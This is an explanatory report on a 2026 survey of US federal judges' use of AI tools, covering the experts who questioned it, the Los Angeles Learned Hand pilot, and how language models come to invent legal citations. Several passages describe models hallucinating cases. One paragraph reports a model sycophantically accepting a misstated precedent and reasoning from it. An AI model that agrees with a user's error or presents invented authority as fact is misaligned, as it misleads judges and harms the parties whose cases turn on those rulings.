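# Legal experts' concerns about the reliability of AI in federal judges' work, April 2026

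## What did the Northwestern survey find about federal judges' use of AI?

On 30 March 2026, researchers at Northwestern University released a survey in which more than 60% of the responding US federal judges said they had used an artificial intelligence (AI) tool in their judicial work. News reports in the following days cited that figure along with legal experts' warnings that such tools sometimes invent cases and facts, which could then appear in rulings. Invented material had already appeared in rulings from at least two federal courts, and the judges withdrew those rulings in July 2025.

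### Judges, chambers and rulings

U.S. Courts' *Types of Federal Judges* describes the work of the four kinds of federal judge the survey covered. District judges run the trial courts, where they handle civil and criminal cases, rule on evidence and sentence defendants. Court of appeals judges usually sit in panels of three and decide whether a district court applied the law correctly. The president nominates both, the Senate confirms them, and they hold office for life unless Congress removes them by impeachment. Magistrate judges work in the district courts and are appointed by district judges for renewable eight-year terms. They issue warrants, hold first appearances in criminal cases and, in most districts, handle pretrial motions. They can also preside over a civil trial if all parties agree. Bankruptcy judges hear only bankruptcy cases, and the court of appeals for their region appoints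 them for renewable 14-year terms.

"Chambers" means both a judge's office and the people who work there: the judge, the assistants, any interns, and the law clerks, who are lawyers the judge employs to research and draft. The judge signs a ruling and is responsible for it, but someone else has often written the first version. Georgetown Law's *In Chambers* (2025), a guide for clerks and interns, gives an example in which the clerk outlines an opinion, the judge comments on the outline, and the clerk then drafts the opinion, often against a deadline. Someone then has to cite-check the draft, which means confirming that each cited source exists, is still good law, and says what the draft cites it for. The Federal Judicial Center's *Law Clerk Handbook* (2020) has a section on this work, with separate parts on checking an opinion and on final proofreading.

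A judge's chambers produces an order, an opinion, or both. An order is the court's binding direction, and an opinion gives the reasons for a decision. The court enters the document on the docket, the case's official public record, which federal courts keep in an electronic filing system. The parties then have to act on it, and lawyers in other cases can cite it.

Most of the AI tools that now assist with this work are built on large language models, programs trained on enormous amounts of text to produce a likely continuation of whatever the user types, which may not be true. When a model presents false content as fact, such as a case that no court ever decided, the result is called a hallucination. One judge in the survey described a law clerk who, out of curiosity, had an AI tool redo a memo she had just finished. Of the 11 cases the tool cited, 10 were fake.

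General-purpose tools such as ChatGPT were not built for law. Legal-specific tools, such as the AI research assistant in the legal database Westlaw, draw on a collection of real cases, commonly through a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Judge Xavier Rodriguez of the federal district court in San Antonio explains the technique in *Judging AI* (2025). The system first searches a chosen set of documents for the passages most relevant to a question. It then sends those passages and the question to the language model, which writes what Rodriguez calls an "open-book" answer. This makes invented cases less likely but does much less to prevent subtler mistakes, such as a wrong summary of what a real case decided.

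### How the researchers drew the sample

Surveys about AI can easily overrepresent people who already like it. According to Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks*, every judge covered in a report from the National Center for State Courts, a research and support body for state courts, was using generative AI. Those judges were already known as early adopters, so the report can't be used to estimate how common the practice is.

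In *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) surveyed a random sample of federal judges about their use of AI. The population was all active federal judges of the four kinds as of August 2025. No definitive list exists, so they compiled one of 1,738 names from the online encyclopedia Ballotpedia, a commercial almanac and the Federal Judicial Center's biographical directory. The list excludes Supreme Court justices, judges of the Court of International Trade and judges of specialized courts such as the Tax Court. It also excludes senior judges, who have reached an age and length of service that let them take a lighter caseload but still handle about 20% of all district and appellate cases.

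The researchers drew a stratified sample, selecting about 29% of the judges in each category. They assigned every judge a random number between 0 and 1 and selected those with the highest numbers until they had filled each category's quota. This produced a sample of 502 judges. Each received a notice by email on 1 December 2025 and a five-minute questionnaire a day later, with three reminders before the survey closed on 19 December.

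By then 112 judges had responded, or 22.3%. Of these, 100 completed the questionnaire, and eight completed everything except the last field, which had malfunctioned. The other four only sent an email saying that they do not use AI in their work, and they count as judges who never use it.

| Type of judge | Active judges | Sampled | Responded | Had used an AI tool at work | Used one weekly or daily |
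|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy | 319 | 92 | 31 (33.7%) | 20 | 10 |
| Magistrate | 612 | 177 | 32 (18.1%) | 20 | 7 |
| District | 630 | 182 | 43 (23.6%) | 23 | 6 |
| Court of appeals | 177 | 51 | 6 (11.8%) | 6 | 2 |
| All | 1,738 | 502 | 112 (22.3%) | 69 | 25 |

The two right-hand columns convert the paper's percentages back into numbers of judges. The paper's discussion of its limitations swaps two of the response rates, giving magistrate judges 23.6% and district judges 18.1%. Based on the counts, the correct rates are 18.1% for magistrate judges (32 of 177) and 23.6% for district judges (43 of 182).

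Daniel Linna, who teaches law and technology at Northwestern, and the computer scientist V.S. Subrahmanian led the project, with the undergraduate Anika Jaitley and the law student Siyu Tao. A task force of the New York City Bar Association collaborated. The fifth author was Judge Rodriguez, one of the best-known users of AI on the federal bench. He helped found the Judicial AI Consortium, which trains judges, according to Axios' *May (A)I approach the bench?* (2026). Before a hearing, he uploads the filings and gets back a timeline and a list of the parties' claims, Wu (2026) reported in the Washington Post's *Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings*. Sometimes he also asks for questions to put to the lawyers. In areas of law he knows well, he sometimes has AI draft the ruling after he has decided the case.

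That last habit appears to be new, since Rodriguez wrote in his 2025 article that he did not, and for the time being would not, use generative AI to draft orders that he filed. In February 2026 Judge Edith Jones of the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court that reviews his decisions, questioned his use of AI in a footnote to an election-law opinion. Zeller argues in *AI Advisory*, a post on a security vendor's blog, that the article Jones cited did not support the insinuation.

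The survey's design limited how much Rodriguez, a co-author and AI enthusiast, could have biased the results. Only the Northwestern researchers saw the raw responses. Rodriguez and the other collaborators received tables, charts and answers stripped of identifying details. The questionnaire's welcome page named Linna and Subrahmanian but not him.

### Which tools, and for what work

The main question asked judges how often they used each of twelve products "in your work as a judge," with the options daily, weekly, monthly, rarely or never. The researchers then classified each judge by the tool that judge used most often. Six judges were daily users and 19 were weekly users, which together make up the widely reported 22.4%. Another 22 used a tool monthly and 22 rarely, bringing the total with some use to 69 judges (61.6%). The remaining 43 (38.4%) had never used any of the twelve.

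Westlaw's AI research features were the most widely used, with 38.4% of judges reporting some use. The same share of judges used no AI at all. ChatGPT came second at 28.6%, followed by CoCounsel, a legal assistant from Westlaw's owner Thomson Reuters, at about 21%. About 15% of judges had used Microsoft's Copilot, and about 15% had used Google's Gemini. The AI products of LexisNexis, Westlaw's main competitor, were at 8%. Three judges had used Perplexity, a general-purpose search tool, and one had used Claude. None had used Harvey or Legora, which are sold mainly to law firms.

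The two groups of tools differ more in how often judges use them than in how many judges use them. Fifteen judges used Westlaw's AI features at least weekly. Five used ChatGPT that often, but none used it daily, and more than half of its 32 users said they used it rarely. Jaitley and colleagues suggest that familiarity with the vendor and a sense that its product is reliable influence which tools judges will use.

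Bankruptcy judges used AI most regularly, with about a third reporting weekly or daily use, compared with 22% of magistrate judges and 14% of district judges. Among district judges, 46.5% had never used any of the tools. All six appeals judges who responded had used at least one, but six is far too few to represent the 177 appeals judges, and the paper treats their answers as anecdotal.

In the survey, 30.0% of judges said they used AI for legal research and 15.5% for reviewing documents. No other named task reached 10%. Grouping document review with related tasks, such as summarizing text and building timelines, brings the figure to 31.8%, slightly ahead of research. Judges also mentioned uses that have little to do with cases, including speeches, slides, grammar questions and, in one instance, historical background on a small country whose jurist was coming to give a talk.

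Very few judges reported using AI in ways that would put its text directly into a ruling. Of the 110 who answered this question, two (1.8%) said they used AI to draft documents filed in cases, and three said they used it to edit them. Two said they used it to "make decisions" and five to "inform decisions". The questionnaire had no question about which decisions they meant, so these could have been anything from a scheduling order to the outcome of a lawsuit.

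Rodriguez's article gives an example of document review and drafting with AI. He had presided over a challenge to a Texas election law with about 80 witnesses, nearly 1,000 exhibits and more than 5,000 pages of trial transcript. With help from a vendor called Merlin, he loaded the record into an AI system and asked how curbside voting works. Within seconds, the system produced a summary that drew on several witnesses and linked each point to the transcript. An intern's summary was narrower and more focused, and Rodriguez thought it would have been the better one to paste into an opinion.

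He then tested the system's drafting, after his chambers had published its own findings in the usual way. The system, running on a 2024 model that its maker has since replaced, wrote 12 pages about one disputed provision, of which two or three were relevant. The rest covered other parts of the law and the claims of parties who had already left the case. None of this was strictly a hallucination, and a judge who knew the case could see the problem at once.

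Judges reported somewhat more AI use by others in their chambers than by themselves, and 39.8% said that their staff used it for legal research. These figures are less reliable than the rest because a judge may not know whether a clerk uses AI, and some respondents wrote that they did not know. Jaitley and colleagues think the figures are more likely to be too low than too high. In the fifth of chambers where the judge formally forbids AI, a clerk who uses it anyway has good reason to hide it.

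Unsurprisingly, judges who use AI at home also tend to use it at work. The researchers used a chi-square test, which compares the observed combinations of answers with those expected if the two habits were unrelated, and found a probability of about 4 in a million that chance alone would produce so strong a pattern. They describe the link as moderate, with a Cramér's V of 0.355 on a scale from 0 to 1. The exact probability deserves some caution because the test spread 108 judges over 25 combinations of answers, and it works poorly with so few in each.

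### Why half the judges said they do not use AI

On the question about tasks, 56 of 110 judges (51%) chose "I don't use AI in my work", though only 38.4% had just answered "never" for every product on the list.

The difference comes from 15 judges who reported using at least one of the products and then said they do not use AI. Seven of them had said they used a product "rarely", five "monthly" and three "weekly". Jaitley and colleagues suggest that the judges either overlooked something or use the tools so seldom that it did not seem worth counting. The second explanation may well be right for the seven, but it is harder to accept for the three who use a tool every week.

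The questions' wording probably played a part too. The first question named products, while the second asked about "AI", which the researchers had deliberately left undefined. A judge who types a question into Westlaw and reads the summary may think of that as using Westlaw rather than AI. One respondent asked whether text prediction would count. Another's reported use was as slight as glancing at Gemini's answer when it appears after a Google search.

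The survey contains two figures for the share of judges who use AI. It is 69 of 112 (61.6%) based on the list of products, and 54 of 110 (49%) based on the judges' own description of their work. The first figure is the better measure of exposure to the tools because it does not depend on what a judge takes "AI" to mean. The second is more relevant to the claim that most judges have made AI part of how they work, and it falls just short of a majority.

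### How far the figures reach beyond 112 judges

Had all 502 judges answered, a fairly simple calculation would show how far the result might lie from the truth about all 1,738. The same calculation is the usual starting point for the 112 who did. For a share p among n respondents from a population of N, the margin of error at 95% confidence is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n) × √((N − n) / (N − 1))

The first square root measures how much a share varies between random samples. The second shrinks the margin slightly because 112 judges are a noticeable fraction of 1,738. The margin is widest when p is 50%. The three factors are then 1.96, 0.0472 and 0.9675, and their product is 9.0 percentage points, as the paper reports. At 61.6%, the margin is about 8.7 points, which gives a range of roughly 53% to 70%. So if the respondents were a random sample of active federal judges, a majority of those judges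 had used one of the tools.

The margins of error grow quickly for smaller groups. For a result of 50%, they are 14.4 points for district judges, about 17 for magistrate and bankruptcy judges, and 39.4 for appeals judges. The gap between bankruptcy judges (65% had used a tool) and district judges (53%) could easily be due to chance. Two of 110 judges said they draft filed documents with AI. By a standard exact calculation, that result is consistent with a true share of about 0.2% to about 6%, or from a handful to more than a hundred judges across the active bench.

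This accounts only for chance in which judges were sampled. It assumes that the judges who responded resemble the 390 of 502 who did not. If none of those 390 had ever used AI, 69 of the 502 judges (13.7%) would be users. If all of them had, the total would be 459 (91.4%). Both extremes are very unlikely, but the survey data alone cannot narrow the range.

AI users are a majority of the whole sample of 502 judges only if more than about 47% of the 390 who did not respond also use AI. Half the sample is 251 judges, and reaching that number would take another 182 users among the non-respondents. Since 62% of respondents were users, the majority would hold even if non-respondents were a good deal less likely to use AI, but not if they were only half as likely.

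Jaitley and colleagues list reasons the survey could have overstated or understated judges' use of AI. Judges interested in AI may have been more willing to spend five minutes on a survey about it, while others may have used AI and preferred not to tell anyone. The timing would have encouraged that reluctance, because the questionnaire went out a little over four months after two federal judges had withdrawn error-filled rulings, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's criticism of them was still recent. The questionnaire also required an email address, so a judge who had let a chatbot draft an order would have been admitting it under his or her own name, although the researchers promised confidentiality.

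The data offer only weak evidence on whether AI users were more likely to respond. Respondents split almost evenly between optimism and concern about AI in the courts, so they were not all enthusiasts. The four judges who wrote in just to say that they do not use AI suggest that some non-users wanted to be counted. Response rates varied by type of judge, but this matters little. Weighting each group by its real share of the bench raises the 61.6% to about 63%, and leaving out the six appeals judges lowers it to about 59%. The best guess seems to be that the headline figure modestly overstates AI use, since people tend to answer surveys about things they do. For drafting and deciding, the survey more likely understates use, because judges could be embarrassed to admit it.

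### What the headlines made of it

In Northwestern Engineering's announcement, *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools*, Linna said the survey was, to the team's knowledge, the first on the subject to use a random sample of federal judges. He said such a sample gives a good foundation for extrapolating to all federal judges, "subject to the limitations of any survey".

Much of the coverage applied the survey's results to federal judges in general, not just to those who responded. Thomsen (2026), in *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds*, wrote for Bloomberg Law that over 60% of federal judges had used an AI tool at least once in their work, but she also reported that 112 of about 500 had responded and that only six were appellate judges. A Reuters summary on Ground News' *Majority of US federal judges are using AI, study finds* went further by saying that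 60% of US federal judges are using AI, which implies current use. ABA Journal's *AI use by federal judges is broad but infrequent, new study shows* first referred to the judges "who responded" but said a paragraph later that nearly one in four judges used AI daily or weekly. Wu reported only what the survey measured, which was that more than 60% of the 112 judges surveyed said they had used one of a set of popular tools at least once.

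Of the 112 federal judges who responded, 69 said they used AI tools, but 22 of those used them rarely. Forty-seven (42% of respondents) used one at least monthly, including 25 who used one weekly or daily. The headline "60% of federal judges use AI" therefore suggests more habitual use than the survey found. It also applies the respondents' answers to the whole bench, which would mean more than a thousand judges use AI. That is a reasonable estimate if the non-respondents are not too different, but the headline doesn't indicate that it is an estimate. The number relevant to concerns about errors in rulings is smaller still, because most of the reported use was for research and reading, where the tool's output reaches the order only through a judge or clerk. The survey did not measure how carefully that person checks it.

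The figures come from a version of the paper dated 26 March 2026 and marked as forthcoming in volume 27 of the *Sedona Conference Journal*, a law journal. Paul, Weiss' *Federal Judges Are Split on AI Use* (2026), a notice from the law firm where one of the survey's organizers works, gives the release date as 30 March. The figures had not been revised by July, when Axios was still reporting that 60% of 112 judges had used at least one AI tool.

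## What worried legal experts in April 2026, and what did judges who use AI reply?

In the Washington Post's article on the survey, Wu wrote that some experts worried AI's unreliability could compromise judges' authority. The only expert he quoted giving this warning was Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago. Posner said that judges make decisions of great importance to people and "just can't gamble with a technology that is not fully understood" and is "known to hallucinate". The article was out by 2 April, when the law blogger Althouse (2026) linked to it, and Minnesota Lawyer reprinted it on 6 April.

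### Who the critics were

At least five other people publicly raised concerns about AI in the courts that month. On 6 April, Scott Greenfield, a New York criminal defense lawyer, responded to the Post on his blog, Simple Justice, in *What Role Should AI Play In Judging?* (2026). The same day, Gilbert (2026), a retired California appeals justice, attacked a Los Angeles pilot program in *'The horror! The horror!'*, a column for the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper. Judges in the program are trying out an AI tool called Learned Hand, named after a celebrated American judge. Two weeks later, Kelley (2026), a California trial judge, took Gilbert's side in *Does the future of judging look like Billings Learned Hand*. The other two spoke on 16 April at Stanford Law School's CodeX conference, which Saxena (2026) covered for the trade site Broadband Breakfast in *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption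 as Caseloads Surge*.

| Critic | Date | Subject | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eric Posner, law professor, University of Chicago | By 2 April | Judges' use of AI in general | Hallucination |
| Scott Greenfield, defense lawyer | 6 April | The Post's article, including the survey | Errors too small to notice |
| Arthur Gilbert, retired appeals justice | 6 April | The Los Angeles pilot | Judges no longer thinking for themselves |
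| Harry Surden, law professor, University of Colorado | 16 April | AI in courts in general | Lawyers' fabricated citations |
| Yvonne Campos, San Diego trial judge | 16 April | AI in courts in general | Judges signing orders without checking them |
| Michael Kelley, California trial judge | 20 April | Gilbert's column and a reply to it | Loss of human reasoning in written decisions |

Of the six, only Greenfield was responding to the survey, and he relied on the Post's account of it. Surden cited the survey's headline figure, but his warning was about lawyers. Gilbert, Campos and Kelley mainly discussed state courts. Althouse did question the survey, noting that it could count only the judges who admitted using AI.

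Chaney, Doherty and Krieger, who reviewed the results for the law firm Reed Smith, were reassured. Krieger thought the most important finding might be that judges draw "a bright line" between using AI to find information and using it to exercise judgment. That finding relies on judges' own answers about using AI for drafting and deciding, the uses they had the most reason to under-report.

Wu interviewed three judges who use AI. One is Xavier Rodriguez, the federal judge who co-wrote the survey. The other two are state trial judges: Christopher Patterson, chief judge of Florida's 14th Circuit, and Samantha Jessner of the Los Angeles County Superior Court. Rodriguez and Patterson said AI saves time, and Patterson added that courts have to find a way to keep up with rising filings. Many state judges have no team of clerks to help with research, so that argument is stronger for them than for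 most federal judges.

### Invented cases

Posner's objection is clearest when a tool invents a case. Someone who loses because of that case has lost under a rule that may not exist, and nobody can reliably predict when a tool will invent a case. Surden said at Stanford that federal courts had seen at least 1,000 recorded incidents of lawyers submitting briefs with fabricated citations. Campos said a California appeals court had reprimanded a trial judge in March for signing an order without checking the parties' citations.

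Some federal judges feel at least as strongly as Posner does. Jaitley and colleagues published survey respondents' optional comments with the results. One judge will ask AI about Malawian history or a football lineup but "won't go anywhere near it for deciding cases". This judge would have to give "serious consideration to resigning" if they published an opinion with hallucinated citations. Another tells clerks that citing a hallucinated case is a firing offense. A third called the constant reports of "zombie cases" terrifying.

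The two rulings that federal judges withdrew in July 2025 discouraged at least one respondent from using AI. This judge wrote that recent cases of judges putting incorrect AI findings into filed opinions prevented them from "exploring AI further at this time". Another cited "recently publicized events" as a reason to doubt that judges have proper safeguards. A respondent who was very optimistic about AI reacted to the same publicity by saying that fear and lack of understanding were holding courts back, and wanted clear guidelines and training as well as the tools.

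The judges Wu interviewed replied that they can check the tools' output. Most legal AI tools link to the laws and cases they cite, so a judge can read the source. Jessner, for example, asks her tool for the controlling California authorities on a subject. This is a good answer to the worry about invented cases. Even Greenfield, writing on Simple Justice, called fake citations "the easiest problems to find", because the error becomes obvious once someone checks the citation.

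Someone still has to check AI's output. A judge who handles 3,500 to 5,500 cases at a time wrote in a survey response that a poor researcher, or someone who wants the easy way out, will be tempted to skip the precautions. The same judge was unlikely to catch fake cases in lawyers' briefs unless the other side pointed them out. Heavy caseloads are the main reason courts give for trying AI, but they also make it more likely that some of its output will go unchecked.

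Judges have even less time to check AI output during a hearing. In March, Magistrate Judge Anthony Porcelli of the federal court in central Florida told a bar association conference that he had recently used an AI tool during a hearing to research a question that came up, according to Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026).

The reply about linked sources also depends on judges using a tool built on a legal database. But some San Diego judges use ChatGPT and Claude for quick legal research and to check the math on child support orders, Campos said in Daily Journal's *Judges are using AI to manage caseloads* (2026). She had surveyed a bench of 135 judges, of whom 10% to 12% responded. Several told her they had tried AI but gave up because it produced inaccurate information.

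### Errors that a citation check misses

Greenfield was more worried about mistakes that nobody notices. Some lawyers labor over every word of a brief, he wrote, and an AI summary can be right in general but omit the detail that decides the case. Because the summary looks competent, the judge has no reason to suspect that anything is missing. He addressed only background work such as research and summaries, and deliberately left out AI that makes decisions or writes opinions.

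In the survey comments, one judge described hearing from a colleague who had used AI to summarize the facts in a transcript, and the summary included a witness who had never testified. Another respondent worried about overlooking a nuance even when reviewing the work of human staff, and believed that AI multiplies the risk.

AI models also tend to agree with what the user seems to believe, which is called sycophancy. In August 2026 Lawfare, a site on law and national security, described a test in which a model answered questions based on the appeals court argument over the law against TikTok. Its answers were impressive, but when one question misstated what an earlier case had decided, the model accepted the mistake and reasoned from it. A judge who misremembers a precedent could get an answer that repeats the error as confidently as if it were correct.

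Rodriguez told Wu that his clerks "would be wasting 30, 45 minutes, an hour" on a chronology that the tool produces instantly. He said he also does his own preparation and the tool is "just an extra set of eyes". If he reads everything himself, the tool can only add to what he would have noticed, and Greenfield's worry mostly goes away. But the tool saves time because nobody else goes through the documents to build the chronology. A wrong date is easy to check against the document it came from, but if the tool leaves out an event, the chronology has no link to the document that describes it.

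The same problem affects another of his examples, a hypothetical age discrimination case in which one party asks for summary judgment, meaning a ruling without a trial. He would upload all the evidence and ask the tool to identify any statements that appear discriminatory. If it found six and missed a seventh, checking the six would not reveal the omission, and the seventh might have been enough to get the employee a trial. The employee's lawyer would normally quote that statement in a brief, but people without a lawyer don't have that safeguard.

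Patterson uses AI to test the parties' legal arguments. His court uses a tool to analyze the law based on the pleadings, and the output indicates whether good law supports a claim. A link will show that the cited case exists, but a judge has to read the case to find out whether it supports the claim, and a judge short of time may be tempted to accept the tool's result.

Rodriguez has a better safeguard for drafts, because he uses AI to write them only in areas of law he knows especially well. An expert has a fair chance of spotting a subtle misstatement of a familiar rule. Expertise helps less with the facts, which are new in every case.

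### Whether the judge is still deciding

A court's authority depends partly on people believing that a judge weighed their case and can explain the decision. Gilbert compared AI to a worm that burrows into our brains and takes over judges' ability to decide cases. He also drew on a 2025 article by James Mixon, managing attorney at a California appeals court, who argued that judges must explain their reasoning in language people can understand and scrutinize. Hidden use of AI makes that reasoning harder to explain and check.

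Posner made a similar argument in a lecture on 16 April, summarized in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* He said AI systems write plausible legal arguments, but it isn't clear that the reasons they give led to their answers. He acknowledged that human judges' published reasons often differ from their real ones too. He also said AI can find patterns across similar cases and write polished opinions. In a case that could go either way, he wanted "a human to flip the coin", so that people could argue about the result. He expected judges to rely more on AI behind the scenes, without always acknowledging it.

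All three judges told Wu that they do not rely on AI to decide how to rule. They use it to produce a starting draft, much as a judge might use a template for a routine order. A slightly longer version of the same article, The Washington Post's *Judges increasingly using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings* (2026), adds that they do this after deciding.

Deciding first directly addresses the fear that software will pick the winner, but it doesn't cover every use of AI. Rodriguez may ask AI to identify weaknesses in a plaintiff's argument before a hearing, when he has not yet ruled. People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. One Los Angeles judge, speaking anonymously in CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026), feared that courts would use an AI analysis as a reference point "and then get stuck to that initial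 analysis". A survey respondent suggested a safer order, in which AI proposes alternative conclusions after the judge's chambers has reached its own.

The most forceful reply to Gilbert came on 13 April from McCormack (2026), a former chief justice of Michigan, in *The horror isn't AI, it's what we're doing without it*. She argued that his objections apply equally to law clerks, who for over a century have drafted rulings for judges to revise and sign without anyone calling it an abdication. McCormack has led the American Arbitration Association, which has developed an AI arbitration platform.

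The comparison with clerks shows that judges need not write every word themselves, but it holds less well for supervision. Kralik (2026), a retired Los Angeles judge, pointed out in August in *Keep humans on the bench* that a judge can train a research attorney, learn how far to trust them, and ignore or reassign one whose work is poor. He had thrown away some research attorneys' drafts himself. His last research attorney knew his views and followed his approach, whereas an AI tool could spread a single misreading of a case through an entire court.

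McCormack also argued that courts are losing public confidence even without AI. She cited high rates of depression and post-traumatic stress among judges, and a Gallup poll that found confidence in the judicial system at a record low of 35%. She thought faster courts would restore some confidence. Her point that delay also hurts people is fair, but it doesn't show that AI errors would do little damage. Amy Cyphert, a law professor at West Virginia University, told Axios in July that AI could add a great deal to the federal courts but could also undermine public confidence, which is already at a historic low.

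Some claims about the courts' workload are doubtful. Saxena reported that Shlomo Klapper, who founded the company behind Learned Hand, told the Stanford conference that federal court filings had grown 346% since 2004. Total filings have grown far less, and the number matches a statistic the federal judiciary has published for civil cases pending more than three years. AI is also adding to the workload. Several survey respondents complained about people without lawyers who use it to produce long, polished filings that are often frivolous.

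In *No 'Horror' here*, Riff (2026), the judge who supervises the Los Angeles court's civil division, defended AI tools and accused Gilbert, a retired justice, of "catastrophizing." He quoted the court's leaders, who had promised that AI would not make or compromise judicial decisions. He also called "simply wrong" a sentence in Gilbert's column about "a digital oracle to which we eagerly outsource" our judgment. Riff attributed the sentence to Gilbert, but ChatGPT had written it. Gilbert had asked ChatGPT for two paragraphs in his style, printed them in the column, and said so in the next paragraph.

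### Research and reasoning skills

The survey respondents explained this worry in more detail than the named critics did. One judge wrote that legal research and analysis are skills, and that relying on AI for them makes people more dependent on it at the expense of their own development. That judge thought judges and clerks "need a diet of research and analysis" to keep thinking critically. Another saw the beginning of "atrophying judicial skills". A third, whose spouse is a teacher, pointed out that the undergraduates of 2025 will be the law clerks of 2030.

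If they are right, the damage would add to the other risks, because someone who does less research becomes worse at noticing when a case summary is slightly wrong, and all the judges rely on human review to catch errors.

The critics offered no direct evidence that this has happened to judges. CalMatters cites a 2025 MIT study as showing that AI models can reduce critical thinking and brain activity, but that study tested volunteers writing essays, which is very different from experienced judges deciding cases. The prediction is plausible, particularly for people still learning. In May, Gilbert (2026) accepted in *The horror of misunderstanding* that AI is useful and described his concern as overreliance.

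McCormack replied that judges don't take the job to hone their craft, and that people come to court to get their problems solved. That is true, but those people also need a judge who can tell whether the research is right. Some chambers have rules that address the problem more directly. One judge lets clerks start their research with AI in Westlaw or Lexis but requires the work they submit to reflect their own efforts. Another allows AI for research but not for reasoning or writing.

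Rodriguez describes his clerks' time on chronologies as wasted, and for a busy court it may be, but building one is also a way for a new lawyer to learn to find what matters in a large record. McCormack's comparison with clerks has the same problem, since a judge who delegates research to a clerk is also training a lawyer.

Judges who decide a case before having AI draft the opinion stay in practice at deciding, but less so at writing. Writing can also test a decision, because a judge who struggles to justify a result may realize it is wrong. A fluent AI draft that supports the chosen result makes that realization less likely. None of the judges' comments in Wu's article addressed the loss of skills.

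### The Learned Hand pilot in Los Angeles

The pilot that Gilbert attacked could test several of these replies. Los Angeles County's Superior Court, the largest trial court in the country, began trying the tool in February 2026, and Learned Hand announced the partnership on 18 March. The contract is worth about $314,000, according to CalMatters. The tool combines language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Six judges and their research attorneys use it to research, summarize motions and help draft tentative rulings, preliminary decisions that California judges often issue before a hearing. The court told Wu that the pilot would last a year and was limited for now to certain civil motions.

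It is not entirely clear whether the judges are using the tool on live cases. A court spokesperson told CalMatters that the testing involves motions that judges have already decided. That would be sensible, because an error could not hurt anyone and the tool's output could be compared with a human ruling. But the contract also allows testing on live cases, and Jessner's description of asking the tool about areas of law she needs to understand sounds like ordinary work. The court would not say whether plaintiffs know that it is testing the tool on their cases. Its policy requires disclosure only when AI has written an entire document, so a judge who edits an AI draft does not have to tell the parties.

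The contract also allows the tool to be used on criminal motions to exclude evidence or challenge a conviction. District Attorney Nathan Hochman objected that a mistake on these motions could wrongly send someone to prison or let a guilty person off. Two anonymous judges objected to using the tool for claims that racial bias tainted a conviction or sentence. The court confirmed that the contract permits this use but said it had not begun. David Slayton, the court's executive officer, said the court would not use the tool beyond civil cases until it had found the tool effective in those cases.

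Riverside County has a smaller pilot under a $10,000 agreement. Seven attorneys there can use the tool, mainly to draft research memos, and the court says they do not use it for tentative rulings. The company also told Wu that trial courts in ten states and the Michigan Supreme Court use its AI.

The Los Angeles court evaluates the tool every quarter. It says it holds the tool to the standards it expects of law clerks and research attorneys, such as accurate research and sound analysis, but has not explained how it measures them. A useful evaluation would compare the number of errors in the tool's drafts with the number in research attorneys' drafts on the same motions. It would also record how many of the tool's errors the judges caught.

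Patterson told Wu that preliminary results from his court's trial of AI tools in Florida were "very positive", but he gave no figures. Klapper told CalMatters that the advantage of a machine over a human is that people can test it for bias, and that his had been tested. As of May, his company had not published the results. In late August, Kralik was still responding to the argument that the Los Angeles court was only testing the system. Neither the court nor the company appears to have released any accuracy figures since.

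## How does an invented citation get into a court's order?

Judges who defend AI tools rely on people to catch the tools' mistakes. Some mistakes are much easier to catch than others, partly because of how a language model writes.

### How a model writes a citation

A language model produces text one word or part of a word at a time. At each step, it calculates how likely every possible next piece is, given the text so far, and picks one of the more likely ones. It learned those likelihoods from its training text, which includes many legal citations. It doesn't look anything up unless it has a search tool.

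Citations follow a rigid format, so they are easy to imitate. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026), a Princeton study of AI errors in court filings, gives the example "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348, 352–53 (2d Cir. 1993)". The parts after the case name are the volume of the Federal Reporter, the page where the case supposedly begins, the pages cited, the court and the year. Every part is plausible. Many cases have that name, and volume 995 does contain decisions from 1993. But page 348 belongs to an unrelated case, Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.

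Nothing about a case predicts its page number, so a model can only learn the number by seeing it. The training text may repeat a famous citation thousands of times and contain an obscure one once or never. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved that a model will tend to make errors on such facts even if its training text contains none. Their proof compares writing true statements with the easier job of recognizing them. Suppose a test contains half true statements and half random false ones, and the model sorts them by how probable it finds each one. Then

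share of false statements it writes ≥ 2 × share it sorts wrongly − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid statements and E is the number of plausible false ones. V/E is tiny for page numbers, because each case has one right answer and hundreds of wrong ones. δ measures how badly the model's probabilities match those of its training text, and it is usually small after the first stage of training. A model that misclassifies 10% of the statements would therefore write false ones at least about 20% of the time. This applies to a model that has completed only that first stage, so it does not give an error rate for any product a judge might use.

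Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know" when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers mostly reward guessing, because the usual tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average. If tests deducted three points for a wrong answer, guessing would raise the average score only when the chance of being right was above 75%. The researchers asked three chatbots, without web search, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and each gave a believable but wrong title.

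Human feedback may make this worse. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones. A model trained on those ratings learns to leave out hedges that might have warned a law clerk.

How much of this developers can fix is disputed. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarizes a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid hallucination on every possible input. It also cites evidence that larger models can estimate fairly well how likely their answers are to be correct, which suggests that they could flag doubtful citations. The proof applies only to the model itself. A product can also check each citation against a database before showing it to the user, so it can filter out nonexistent cases even when the model invents them.

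### What retrieval leaves unsolved

Legal-specific tools use retrieval, so the model can copy a real citation from the passages it receives instead of generating one from memory. But the search may miss the controlling case, or the model may misread a passage.

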